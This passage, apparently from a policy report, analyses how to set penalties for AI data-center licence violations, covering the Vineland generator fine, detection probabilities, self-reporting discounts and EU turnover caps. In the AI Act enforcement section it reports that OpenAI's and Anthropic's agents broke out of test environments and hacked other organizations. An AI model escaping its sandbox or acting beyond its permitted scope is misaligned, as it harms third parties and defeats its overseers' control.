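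On September 22, 2026, New Jersey fined DataOne, the company building the Vineland data center, $1.07 million for installing and running 62 gas-fired generators without air permits. The state's environmental agency called this by far its largest enforcement action against a data center (Hayes 2026, *NJ fines data center $1 million for illegally powering facility*). DataOne, which may appeal, disputes that the generators needed permits but says it will apply for them.

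The fine averages about $17,000 per generator, though the state may not have calculated it that way. For some operating-permit violations, the New Jersey Administrative Code (2016) does add together the penalties for each source of pollution at a site, up to a daily maximum.

The generators had been running for much longer than the state's announcement suggested. Inspectors saw them on July 29, 2026, and said they had not observed any on a visit the previous December. But Simon (2026, *REVEALED*) obtained a letter in which DataOne told the state that 16 generators had started running in October 2025 and 16 more in early February, and that all 62 had run by June. Together they had logged more than 46,000 hours when inspectors saw them.

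The fine therefore comes to about $23 for each hour a generator ran. Marcellus Drilling News' *NJ Hits Vineland Data Center with $1.07M Fine Over 62 Gas Generators* (2026) puts the generators' combined capacity at nearly 123 megawatts, or about 2 megawatts each. The fine added about 1.2 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour if they ran at full output, or 2.3 cents if they ran at half.

The deal values that some coverage compares with the fine are poor measures of what Nebius gained by violating. The contract's value is revenue before costs, and Nebius could earn most of it lawfully once the site had permitted power. WHYY and Simon both give $17 billion for the deal between Nebius and Microsoft, while Hayes uses the same number for the project itself. The fine is about 0.006% of that sum. The headline of *New Jersey hits Microsoft-linked AI data center with record fine* (Morales, 2026) links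 the site to a $33 billion deal. It is unclear what that figure covers, and it may include contracts for other sites.

The gain is whatever the companies earned or saved by having those generators when they did, and there appears to be no public estimate of it. *New Jersey's largest data center accused of 'violating federal law'* (Simon, 2026) reports that in August the site was still only partly complete, with at least 45 of the generators running. Its first phase was due to open later in the year. The generators may have been powering chips for paying customers, or mostly testing and construction. Any profit might have gone to Nebius or Microsoft rather than DataOne.

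If all 123 megawatts had powered chips that earned as much as those in the worked example, the profit would have been roughly $1.2 million a day, more than the whole fine. If only a tenth of the capacity had earned money at that rate, the fine would have equaled about nine days' profit.

Getting a permit first could have taken a long time. New Jersey treats any site that could emit more than 25 tons of nitrogen oxides a year as a major source, and two experts Simon consulted estimated that these generators could emit more than 1,500 tons at full use. A major source needs extensive environmental review, the best available pollution controls and a public comment period before construction can start. DataOne might instead have waited for the fuel cells it plans to use permanently. In either case, it may have gained many days.

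The state also let the generators keep running for 45 days while DataOne sought permits, according to *New Jersey says DataOne's 62 generators are illegal* (Simon, 2026). If all 123 megawatts had been in profitable use, those 45 days would have been worth about $55 million, or 50 times the fine.

### Getting the data

A regulator that licensed the facility could demand records that outsiders never see, and the most useful ones already exist before any dispute begins:

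- Customer contracts give the price of the computing and the date when payments start. They also show whether a late opening would have postponed the income or lost it, and whether the customer could have cancelled or claimed compensation for delay.
- Utilization records, such as electricity meter readings and logs of chip use, show how much of the facility was working on each day. An operator that opened with only a fifth of its chips installed gained far less than its planned capacity would suggest.
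- Internal forecasts show what the operator expected to gain when it decided to go ahead.

Forecasts matter because the expected gain can differ greatly from the actual one. The advisory panel imagined a company that illegally builds on a wetland and then fails to make a profit. A penalty based on its actual gain would recover nothing, even though the company broke the law in the hope of making money. The panel could not agree on a general rule for when to use expected gains, but it suggested estimating them from the business plan that managers showed to their board or from the average profits of similar ventures. Expected gain is the better measure for deterrence because operators consider it when deciding whether to violate.

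A developer that uses a cluster only for its own models has no customer contract to hand over. The regulator could instead use the market price of renting the same computing power for the same period. Using the market price also helps when a subsidiary rents to its parent at an artificially low price, which would make the subsidiary's profit look small.

### How estimates go wrong

The hardest fact to establish may be the date the operator could lawfully have opened. In the worked example, each day of error changes the estimated gain by $10 million. An operator might claim that the regulator would have approved it within three weeks if it had applied, which would cut the gain from $600 million to $210 million. The regulator might have little evidence against that claim beyond how long it took to approve other sites.

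Delay in collecting the penalty also increases the operator's gain. If the operator pays three years after the violation and has earned 10% a year on the money, its $600 million has grown to about $800 million. BEN accounts for this growth, but a penalty fixed in dollars on the day of the violation would not.

Small choices can also lower an estimate. BEN's standard settings use the highest tax rate and the fastest depreciation schedule, and the EPA acknowledges that both tend to reduce the result. Such cautious settings make a settlement easier to defend, but a gain-based penalty can fail to deter if the estimate is even slightly too low (see the previous section).

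The law could deal with these problems by setting a default gain and letting the operator prove that the true figure was lower. With revenue of $12 million a year per megawatt and a 30% margin, the default would be about $10,000 per megawatt for each day of early operation. An operator whose income was only postponed could show its contracts and pay less, while one that gained more than the default would have no reason to come forward. The default should therefore be high, and the regulator should update it every year. If Nebius's new contracts do bring in $20 million to $25 million per megawatt each year, $10,000 a day is already too low.

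## Estimating and raising the chance of detection

A regulator can count the violations it catches but not the ones it misses, so it can't calculate p from its own records. Case numbers don't even reliably show whether p is rising or falling. If prosecutors bring more price-fixing cases this year than last, they may be catching a larger share of offenders, or more companies may be offending, as Ormosi points out in *A tip of the iceberg?* (2011). If a regulator estimates p at 50% when it is really 10%, it will set the penalty at a fifth of what deterrence requires.

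### Estimates from price-fixing cartels

Much of the research on this problem concerns cartels, groups of competing companies that secretly agree on prices. Cartels are a reasonable comparison for hidden licence violations because both are deliberate and profitable.

Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, inferred p from how long convicted US cartels had lasted. They assumed that a cartel faces the same chance of ending each year. That chance is then roughly one divided by the average lifetime, so an average lifetime of six and a half years implies a yearly chance of about 15%. They concluded that a price-fixing conspiracy had at most a 13% to 17% chance of indictment in a given year.

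Later studies using the same method mostly gave similar results. García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín (2019), in *Probability of cartel detection in Spain*, estimated the chance at 10.7% for Spain and cited an earlier estimate of about 13% for the European Union. The newest estimate, from Galano and García Oré (2026) in *Probability of Cartel Detection*, is higher, at 18% to 31% a year for Peru, with a midpoint of 25%.

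All of these figures are upper limits, because cartels also collapse on their own. Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?*, showed that data on cartel lifetimes reveal how often cartels end but not why. If 15% end each year, the authorities might be catching all 15%, or catching only 5% while about 10% collapse on their own. In the second case, two-thirds of cartels are never discovered. Many later authors, including Harrington himself, had wrongly treated the 15% as the chance of getting caught.

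Caught cartels can also differ from the ones that escape. Easily discovered cartels are overrepresented in the sample and tend to be short-lived, which makes the yearly chance of detection look too high. The estimate is also pulled down because cartels prone to collapse have often disappeared before anyone finds them. In most of Harrington and Wei's simulations, the resulting error in average cartel lifetime was under 20%.

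For a facility licence the distortion could be much worse, because some violations are much easier to detect than others. Suppose 10 operators have unpermitted turbines and 20 have unreported training runs. If the regulator catches 90% of the first group and 5% of the second, it will find nine turbine violations and one unreported run, so turbines will look like the bigger problem even though unreported runs are twice as common.

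### Putting an estimate into a penalty

Peru's competition authority, INDECOPI, explicitly uses the probability of detection, p, when it sets fines. According to Galano and García Oré, its 2013 guidelines recommended probabilities of 41% to 60% for collusion, and a 2021 decree set a range of 26% to 54%, both without any explanation of where the numbers came from. Relying on unexplained estimates can make fines too small. If the true probability is 25%, a fine calculated with 54% is less than half as large as it should be.

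That comparison is rough because the estimates are chances per year, and a violation may last for several years. García-Verdugo and colleagues account for this by setting the fine at no less than the yearly gain divided by the yearly chance of detection. An operator that saves $20 million a year by not staffing its security system, with a 15% chance of detection each year, would need to face a fine of at least about $133 million. Dividing five years of savings by the one-year chance would wrongly give $667 million, five times as much.

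A licensing regulator, unlike antitrust researchers, could estimate p by sending two teams to inspect the same facilities independently. Suppose each team finds 20 violations and five are on both lists. Each team has then found a quarter of what the other found, which suggests that p is about 25% and that there are about 80 violations in all. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. Ormosi applied a more elaborate version to companies that the European Commission had caught in cartels more than once, and concluded that less than a fifth of cartels are discovered.

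The method also tends to overestimate p, because it misses violations that neither team could ever find. The estimate would be imprecise too, because there are so few frontier facilities. Five matches out of 20, for example, are consistent with a detection rate from 9% to 49%, and therefore a detection multiplier from 2 to 11.

### Violations visible from outside

Anyone with an aircraft or a satellite image can see a building going up. Gas turbines are also easy to see, though an ordinary photograph may not show whether they are running. Thermal cameras do show this, because a running turbine gives off a lot of heat.

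In early 2026 the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight flew a thermal drone over the plant in Southaven, Mississippi, that powers xAI's (now SpaceXAI's) data centers. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that the site had 27 turbines without permits and that 15 of them were running. Gillies recounts in *Inside the reporting* that the reporter rented the drone and flew it from the backyard of a resident across the street, because airspace rules kept him too low at a nearby park. Three experts, including a former head of air enforcement at the EPA, reviewed the images. Emails that Floodlight obtained through public records requests confirmed the number of turbines and showed that some had been running since at least November.

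So one reporter with rented equipment could establish the facts, but no penalty followed. Mississippi's environmental agency stood by its exemption for mobile turbines, although the EPA had restated in January that such turbines need permits. The EPA declined to answer questions about the turbines and referred Floodlight to local authorities. In Memphis in 2025, an environmental group had photographed more than 30 unpermitted turbines from an airplane, and county officials also maintained that the turbines didn't need permits.

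For deterrence, p has to be the chance that the regulator both finds a violation and penalizes it. If outsiders spot 95% of unpermitted turbines but regulators penalize only one in five of those cases, p is 19%, about the same as for a well-hidden cartel. In that situation, a clearer permit rule would raise p more than another drone would.

Visible violations can also go unnoticed for months, as the first generators at Vineland did.

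### Violations that stay hidden

From the air, an unreported training run looks like ordinary business, and the facility draws about the same power whether its chips are training a model or serving customers. A false customer check in a file or a forgotten administrator account can't be seen from outside the building either. The regulator may learn of a security lapse only after a theft.

The table shows how much the chance of detection affects penalties, assuming each violation gains the operator $100 million. The probabilities are guesses, and those for hidden violations are close to or below the cartel estimates.

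| Violation | What could reveal it | Assumed p | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpermitted building or turbines | Aerial and thermal images | 80% | $125 million |
| Starting up before approval | Power draw, heat | 60% | $167 million |
| Unreported training run | Chip logs, employees | 20% | $500 million |
| False customer check | Audit of customer files | 15% | $667 million |
| Security lapse | Technical audit, or a theft | 10% | $1 billion |

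Penalties for hidden violations are larger and more sensitive to errors in estimating p, the chance of detection. If p for turbines were 75% instead of 80%, the penalty would rise from $125 million to $133 million. If p for a security lapse were 5% instead of 10%, that penalty would rise from $1 billion to $2 billion.

A well-drafted licence can make some hidden violations visible. In the worked example from earlier sections, an operator started up 60 days before meeting a security condition. Outsiders can't see whether a facility has met such a condition, and with a one-in-four chance of detection the penalty had to be $2.4 billion. But if the licence forbids starting up without written approval, the regulator only needs to compare the date of approval with the date the facility began drawing power. If that raised the chance of detection to 90%, a penalty of $667 million would be enough.

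### Audits and meters

Inspectors see only a small part of what happens at a complex site. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, senior managers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission once estimated that their inspectors witness or evaluate about 5% of a US nuclear plant's activities each year. If inspectors chose activities at random and recognized every violation they saw, a one-time lapse would have a 5% chance of detection and a multiplier of 20. But they concentrate on the equipment that matters most, so the chance should be higher for serious violations. They also miss some violations in the activities they inspect. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, had to allow for undetected violations when he analyzed more than 1,000 of the commission's inspections.

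Meters run continuously and cost little once installed. A power meter would show when a facility started up, but it should be on the facility's own supply, since an operator with gas turbines may draw little from the grid. Logs of chip use would help detect training runs. On 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 2 × 10^26 operations would take about 58 days, and an operator would find it hard to explain why else that many chips had worked together for two months. An operator might still falsify the logs or split the run between sites. Auditors could check the logs against the power readings and the customers' bills.

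### Paying whistleblowers

Dozens of employees might know about an unreported training run. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that detection depended heavily on employees, the media and industry regulators, as well as on investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission. People were significantly more likely to come forward if they had access to information or stood to receive a reward.

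The US Justice Department began offering rewards for reports of criminal antitrust violations in July 2025. Financier Worldwide's *Cartel hunt* says the award is usually 15% to 30% of the fine, if the fine is at least $1 million. On the same terms, someone who exposed an unreported training run would receive $75 million to $150 million if the operator were fined $500 million. If such awards raised the chance of detection from 20% to 40%, the penalty needed to deter the same violation would fall to $250 million, and the state would still keep at least $175 million after paying the award.

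Awards this large might lead an employee to wait for a violation to grow before reporting it, so the law should probably cap the award and reduce it for delay. Polinsky and Shavell add that offering rewards to everyone can lead too many people to spend effort hunting for the same violators. Limiting awards to people with inside knowledge would avoid most of that wasted effort.

The EU's AI Office, which has enforced the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026, runs a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI providers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the tool but mentions no reward.

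### Discounts for self-reporting

An operator that reports its own violation should pay less than the full penalty. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, argued that it should pay the expected penalty for staying silent, or slightly less. The unreported training run in the table has a penalty of $500 million and a 20% chance of detection, so an operator that stays silent expects to pay $100 million. If it can report and pay $99 million, it will report. The discount barely weakens deterrence because a violator still expects to pay almost as much as before.

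The right discount here is therefore about 80%. With a 30% discount, the operator would pay $350 million to escape an expected cost of $100 million, so nobody would take it. Kaplow and Shavell thought that real discounts were often too small for this reason. A discount can also be too large. If a self-reporter paid only $20 million, any operator could gain $100 million from an unreported run, confess, and keep $80 million.

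Since F is at least G/p, the expected penalty pF is at least G. A self-reporter should therefore pay back at least its whole gain. The 25% safety margin from earlier would raise the full penalty to $625 million and the expected penalty to $125 million. Any charge between $100 million and $125 million would then take away the operator's profit and still give it a reason to report.

Self-reporting benefits the regulator partly by reducing the number of audits. Suppose there are 50 facilities, 10 of them hiding a violation, and the regulator audits one in five at $5 million each, for a total of $50 million. If the 10 violators report themselves, the regulator can audit one in five of the remaining 40, for $40 million. The saving is small next to the penalties. For security lapses, the main benefit is probably that the operator can fix the lapse sooner, before anyone steals a model.

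The discount should shrink as evidence builds up. Once an investigation has raised the chance of a penalty to 70%, the same operator should pay about $350 million. For violations that monitoring reveals anyway, Kaplow and Shavell expected little or no saving. Their example is a police officer who has to keep watching a road even if some speeding drivers confess. Unpermitted turbines are similar, and at p = 80% the discount would be only 20%.

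Some operators will stay silent even under a well-designed scheme. One that knows its chance of detection is 5% expects to pay only $25 million, so it won't report itself and pay $99 million. Others may fear consequences that the discount doesn't cover. Since 1996, Peru has offered immunity from fines to cartel members who confess, but Galano and García Oré report that nobody applied under the original law, possibly because confessing could still lead to criminal prosecution. Peru removed the criminal penalty in 2008, and the first application came in 2012. A facility licence should say whether an operator that reports itself could still face prosecution or lose its licence. US nuclear regulators already give plants credit for identifying their own violations.

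### Certainty against severity

In the basic model, doubling the chance of detection, p, deters exactly as much as doubling the penalty. Research on ordinary crime suggests that the chance of being caught matters more than the severity of the punishment. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which draws on the work of the criminologist Daniel Nagin, calls the certainty of being caught a "vastly more powerful deterrent" than the punishment. Nagin's review for economists, *Deterrence* (2013), found that studies of increased police presence consistently show a deterrent effect, while lengthening already long prison sentences has a modest effect at most. Nagin refined the point in a later chapter, also titled *Deterrence*, arguing that it is the certainty of apprehension that deters, whatever punishment follows.

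This evidence probably applies only partly to companies. Adding five years to a 20-year prison sentence may mean little to a 19-year-old, but a company's lawyers will notice the difference between a $100 million fine and a $1 billion one. Corporate fines are also often so low that raising them is not like lengthening an already long prison sentence. An arrest also disrupts a person's life at once, whereas a company that gets caught may hire lawyers and keep operating.

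There is little direct evidence on companies. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) studied the US leniency programme of 1993, which offers lighter treatment to cartel members who confess. Discoveries of cartels rose at first and then fell below their earlier level, which is consistent with the programme both catching more cartels and deterring new ones. This fits the view that certainty deters companies too, but the programme also lowered the penalty for those who confessed, so the study can't isolate the effect of certainty. It also doesn't show whether higher fines would have worked as well.

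Polinsky and Shavell note that behavior depends on the chance of detection people believe they face, so an increase in the actual chance from 10% to 15% might have little effect until they learn of it. A power meter has an advantage over a larger inspection budget because the operator knows about it from the first day.

For companies, the stronger argument for certainty is that a penalty can rise only as far as the law allows and the company can pay. Once the penalty reaches that limit, the regulator can add deterrence only by raising p.

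## Setting the ceiling as a share of turnover

A fixed maximum penalty soon becomes trivial for a company whose revenue grows by billions of dollars a year. A cap set as a share of turnover avoids this because it rises with revenue. The EU and the UK use such caps in their laws on privacy, AI and cyber security.

### The European caps

The best-known caps are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Under Article 83, a company that breaks the law's basic principles, such as the rules on consent, can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of other duties, such as keeping personal data secure, the limits are €10 million and 2%. The UK's version, *Article 83 General conditions for imposing administrative fines*, has the same percentages, with fixed sums of £17.5 million and £8.7 million.

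The GDPR binds organizations that decide how to use personal data and the companies that process it for them, often including cloud providers. An operator whose weak security let thieves copy customer records could be fined up to the 2% cap. If the thieves took model weights instead, the GDPR might not apply, since it protects only personal data.

The EU's AI Act has two sets of fines. Article 99, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, covers AI systems. It caps fines at 7% of turnover or €35 million for prohibited practices, 3% or €15 million for most other violations, and 1% or €7.5 million for giving authorities false or incomplete information. Article 101 covers general-purpose AI models and lets the European Commission fine their providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million.

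The model rules apply to a data center operator only if it is also a model provider. Microsoft would be liable under Article 101 for its own model, but not for one that Anthropic trains on Microsoft's machines.

Cyber security law does cover these facilities. The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 applies to companies that sell cloud or data-center services. It requires each member state to set maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2% of turnover for "essential" entities, which include most large companies in these sectors, and €7 million or 1.4% for "important" ones. Like the Singapore resilience licence, the directive excludes data centers that a company runs only for itself. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would cover such in-house data centers if they had at least 10 megawatts of computing equipment, and data centers that serve other businesses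 if they had at least 1 megawatt.

| Law | Whom it binds | Highest cap | Lower caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Users and processors of personal data | 4% or €20 million | 2% or €10 million |
| AI Act, Article 99 | Mainly providers and deployers of AI systems | 7% or €35 million | 3% or €15 million; 1% or €7.5 million |
| AI Act, Article 101 | Providers of general-purpose models | 3% or €15 million | None |
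| NIS2 | Cloud and data-center services, among others | 2% or €10 million | 1.4% or €7 million |
| UK cyber bill, as introduced | Cloud services and data centers, among others | 4% or £17 million | 2% or £10 million |

In nearly all these laws, the percentage overtakes the fixed sum at a turnover of around €500 million, so the fixed sums matter little for an established frontier operator but could matter for a new one with no revenue yet. Article 99 makes an exception for small and medium-sized companies, whose cap is the lower of the two amounts. The EU's usual definition of such a company requires fewer than 250 staff and either low turnover or a small balance sheet. A facility licence should not copy this exception, because an independent company with 100 employees and a half-built data center worth billions might qualify, and if it had no turnover, its 3% cap would be zero.

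### The cap for refusing information

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines for model providers at 3% of turnover or €15 million. This cap covers every violation, including refusing to give the Commission information, supplying misleading information, and denying access to a model. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, contradicts the official text by giving a cap of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for refusing to provide information or access.

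The 1% figure probably comes from Article 99, where it applies to false or incomplete answers to national authorities. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) put the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, in charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model. For those systems, the 1% cap now also applies to misleading answers to the AI Office, and the 3% cap applies to defying one of its formal decisions.

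A guilty operator would refuse to hand over information if the penalty for refusing were lower than the penalty for the violation. Suppose a company with $100 billion in turnover fails to report a training run. If the cap is 3% of turnover for the violation and 1% for withholding the logs, and the regulator can't prove the violation without the logs, the company can reduce its maximum penalty from $3 billion to $1 billion by withholding them. A facility licence should therefore set the cap for withholding evidence at least as high as the cap for the violation.

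### Whose turnover counts

For a subsidiary like SpaceX's MZX Tech, the cap depends on how the law defines an undertaking. Bird & Bird's *Guide to the GDPR* explains that the GDPR takes its definition from competition law. Under competition law, a parent and its subsidiary form one undertaking if the parent has decisive influence over the subsidiary's conduct, and courts presume this influence if the parent owns all or nearly all of the subsidiary's shares.

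The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, confirmed this reading in December 2023 in *Deutsche Wohnen*, a case about a German property company that had kept tenants' data too long. It held that regulators must calculate the maximum fine from the turnover of the whole undertaking. It also held that they can fine a company only for intentional or negligent violations, but need not identify the employee responsible.

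The Court went further in *ILVA*, decided in February 2025. ILVA is a Danish furniture chain that had failed to delete the data of at least 350,000 former customers. Prosecutors sought a fine of 1.5 million kroner (about €200,000), based partly on its parent group's turnover, but a district court looked only at ILVA and imposed 100,000 kroner. The Court of Justice held that the group's turnover sets the maximum. It added that the group's economic strength is relevant when a court chooses the actual fine, which must still be proportionate to the violation.

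Under this approach, the cap for MZX Tech would depend on SpaceX's revenue. At its third-quarter rate of $14.6 billion a quarter, SpaceX would take in about $58 billion a year, so a 3% cap would be about $1.75 billion.

It is less clear whether the undertaking rule applies to model providers. Article 99 refers to the turnover of an "undertaking", but Article 101 refers only to the turnover of "providers". The Digital Omnibus mentions providers "forming part of the same undertaking", which suggests that the legislators knew the difference. But Article 101 also requires fines to be dissuasive, and a cap would not be dissuasive if a company could shrink it by moving its model into a small subsidiary. The Court may have to decide whether the rule applies if the Commission ever fines the subsidiary of a large group.

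A licensing law can avoid the question of whose turnover counts by following NIS2, which expressly refers to the undertaking to which the entity belongs. The law should also make the parent liable for paying the penalty. Otherwise a court might approve a $1.75 billion penalty against a subsidiary with almost no money. Shared ownership needs its own rule. If three investors each own a third of a data center, it might be hard to show that any of them controls it, and the cap could then be based only on the data center's own revenue.

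### From the ceiling to the actual fine

The GDPR leaves a regulator free to choose any amount up to the cap. To make these choices more consistent, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* in 2023. The method has five steps:

1. **Identify the conduct.** The regulator decides whether it is dealing with one violation or several, and which provisions the company broke.
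2. **Find a starting amount.** It grades the violation by seriousness. The starting amount is up to 10% of the legal maximum for low seriousness, 10% to 20% for medium and 20% to 100% for high. Regulators can reduce the amount for smaller companies, but above €500 million in turnover the cap already reflects the company's size.
3. **Adjust for the facts.** Past violations raise the fine, for example, and steps to repair the damage lower it. The regulator can also raise it to take account of the company's financial gain.
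4. **Check the maximum.** The total may not exceed the turnover cap.
5. **Check the result.** The regulator asks whether the fine is effective, dissuasive and proportionate, and changes it if not.

In the worked example, an operator gained $600 million by starting up 60 days before meeting a security condition. If its parent had a turnover of $100 billion, a 3% cap would limit the penalty to $3 billion. Under this method, grading the violation as medium would give a starting amount of $300 million to $600 million, which would at most cancel the gain. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the penalty has to be $2.4 billion, or 80% of the maximum, for the expected penalty to equal the gain. The regulator could start that high only by grading the violation as highly serious.

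The method has no step that accounts for the probability of detecting a violation. A regulator could consider that probability when it asks whether the fine is dissuasive, but by then it has already chosen a figure. A licensing regulator should divide the starting amount by the probability of detection, so that fines start higher for violations that are harder to detect.

### How large the biggest fines have been

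Regulators have rarely imposed fines near the GDPR cap. The table compares some of the largest fines up to the end of 2025 with the whole group's turnover in the year before the decision. The percentages are approximate because they depend on exchange rates and because TikTok's parent, ByteDance, is a private company whose revenue is known only from press reports.

| Company fined | Year | Fine | Share of group turnover | Share of the 4% maximum |
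|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Facebook) | 2023 | €1.2 billion | 1.1% | 27% |
| Amazon | 2021 | €746 million | 0.2% | 6% |
| TikTok | 2025 | €530 million | 0.4% | 9% |
| Meta (Instagram) | 2022 | €405 million | 0.4% | 10% |
| Uber | 2024 | €290 million | 0.8% | 21% |

The €1.2 billion fine, the largest under the GDPR in the period, was for sending Europeans' data to the United States without adequate protection. Ireland's regulator, which was in charge of the case, had not planned to fine Meta for this. It did so only because the Board, where the other regulators sit, overruled it and told it to set the starting point for the fine at between 20% and 100% of the maximum.

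These figures show that a high cap may go largely unused. If a licensing regulator also stayed below 30% of its maximum, a 3% cap would work like a cap of 0.9%. For the parent with $100 billion in turnover, that is $900 million, less than half of what the worked example requires. The figures don't prove that the fines were too small, because they don't measure what the companies gained or how likely they were to be caught. Companies have challenged many of these fines in court, and much of the money remains unpaid.

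### Enforcing the AI Act since August 2026

The Commission has had the power to fine model providers since 2 August 2026. Some models are still exempt in practice because, according to WSGR Data Advisor, providers generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedure for fining providers. Before it fines a provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. In urgent cases it can temporarily block a model from the market before it opens formal proceedings. It has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts this period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding time spent in court. An unreported training run that stayed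 hidden for five years would escape a fine.

The regulation contains no method for calculating the fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, and any commitments the provider has made. It does not mention the provider's gain, which Article 99 lists among the factors for setting fines related to AI systems. The Commission could still treat the gain as part of the gravity, but a provider cannot predict from these rules whether a given violation would cost it 0.1% of turnover or 3%.

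In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes informal technical talks with providers as its first choice, with formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They covered cyber security, safety and copyright, the EU's technology commissioner told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

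Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, puts the number of companies at more than 30. That may overstate how many had to answer questions about security, because Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* links that figure to a separate set of requests about copyright.

In October the Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments over the summer and hacked other organizations. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. But in early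 December the Commission said it had only sent questions and was still assessing the answers. It appears to have fined nobody under Article 101 so far.

A fine over these incidents might not survive a legal challenge. The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' models escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers such escapes. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might instead count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A facility licence could avoid this gap by applying its security conditions from the moment the chips are switched on, whether for testing or for serving customers.

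The AI Office is also short of staff. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation from the policy group Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If understaffing halved the chance of detection, the Commission would have to double its fines to deter violations equally well, and a 3% cap might be too low to allow that.

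### The caps in the worked example

The worked example shows how differently the same percentage affects two owners. Suppose the facility belongs either to a parent with $100 billion in turnover or to a stand-alone company that had $5 billion last year, before the facility opened. The second case is realistic because CoreWeave's 2025 revenue was about $5 billion. Either owner gains $600 million from the early start.

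| Turnover cap | Parent with $100 billion | Stand-alone company with $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2 billion | $100 million |
| 3% | $3 billion | $150 million |
| 4% | $4 billion | $200 million |
| 7% | $7 billion | $350 million |

For the parent, a 3% cap is just high enough to allow the required penalty of $2.4 billion plus the 25% safety margin. With a 2% cap, the regulator could deter the parent only by catching at least 30% of such violations.

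None of these caps would deter the stand-alone company. Under a 3% cap, it would keep $450 million of its gain even if the regulator caught it every time. A $2.4 billion penalty would require a cap of 48% of its turnover. Waiting until the facility's own revenue counted toward turnover would not help much, because even at $12 billion a year, a 3% cap would limit the penalty to $360 million, still less than the gain.

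A turnover cap works best against operators that belong to much larger companies and worst against specialists, whose gain from a single violation can be large compared with their total revenue.

### Last year's revenue and fast growth

All the EU caps use turnover from the preceding financial year, which can be far out of date for AI companies. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier.

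If Anthropic's revenue in every quarter of 2025 had matched the third quarter's, its total for the year would have been $5.6 billion. A 3% cap based on that total would be $168 million, less than one day's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A 3% cap based on the current rate of $68 billion a year would be about $2 billion, 12 times as much.

The cap then depends heavily on the date of the decision. The Board's guidelines use turnover from the financial year before the regulator's decision, not the year before the violation, and the AI Act's similar wording probably means the same. The growth rates Fortune reports imply that Anthropic's revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second, which brings the total for the first nine months to about $33 billion once the third quarter is included. A fine imposed in December 2026 would be capped at roughly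 $170 million. If the decision came a month later, the cap for the same violation would be at least $1 billion, and about $1.5 billion if fourth-quarter revenue matched the third.

Investigations take time, which reduces the lag's effect on deterrence. An operator deciding whether to violate should consider the cap that will apply when the regulator reaches its decision. If its revenue doubles every year and the decision comes two years after the violation, the cap will reflect twice the revenue it had when it broke the rules. The lag weakens deterrence more when a regulator acts quickly, which is when penalties should otherwise deter best.

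A shrinking company presents the opposite problem, because its cap falls while the case goes on. EU competition law partly addresses this. In *Britannia Alloys* (2007), the Court of Justice let the Commission base the cap on an earlier year's turnover for a company that had sold its business and had no turnover in the year before the decision.

A licensing law could base the cap on the highest turnover from the year of the violation, the year before the decision, or the latest four quarters. For Anthropic, using the latest four quarters would raise the December cap from about $170 million to more than $1 billion.

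### Whether revenue is the right measure

Economists object that revenue measures neither the violator's gain nor the harm. *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue* (Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo, 2013) develops this criticism for fines on price-fixing cartels and identifies three distortions.

A fine proportional to revenue acts like a tax on sales, so a cartel can reduce it by selling less at a higher price. Suppose customers buy 100 − P units at a price of P dollars, and each unit costs $20 to make. With no fine, a cartel maximizing its profit would charge $60. If it expected to lose 20% of its revenue in fines, it would charge $62.50, and customers would be worse off. A fine proportional to profit would leave the price at $60.

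Differences in profit margins cause another distortion. A 3% ceiling would give two operators with $12 billion each in revenue the same maximum penalty of $360 million. That is 7.5% of a year's operating profit for an operator with a 40% operating margin, but half of it for one with a 6% margin, which is close to CoreWeave's in the third quarter of 2026.

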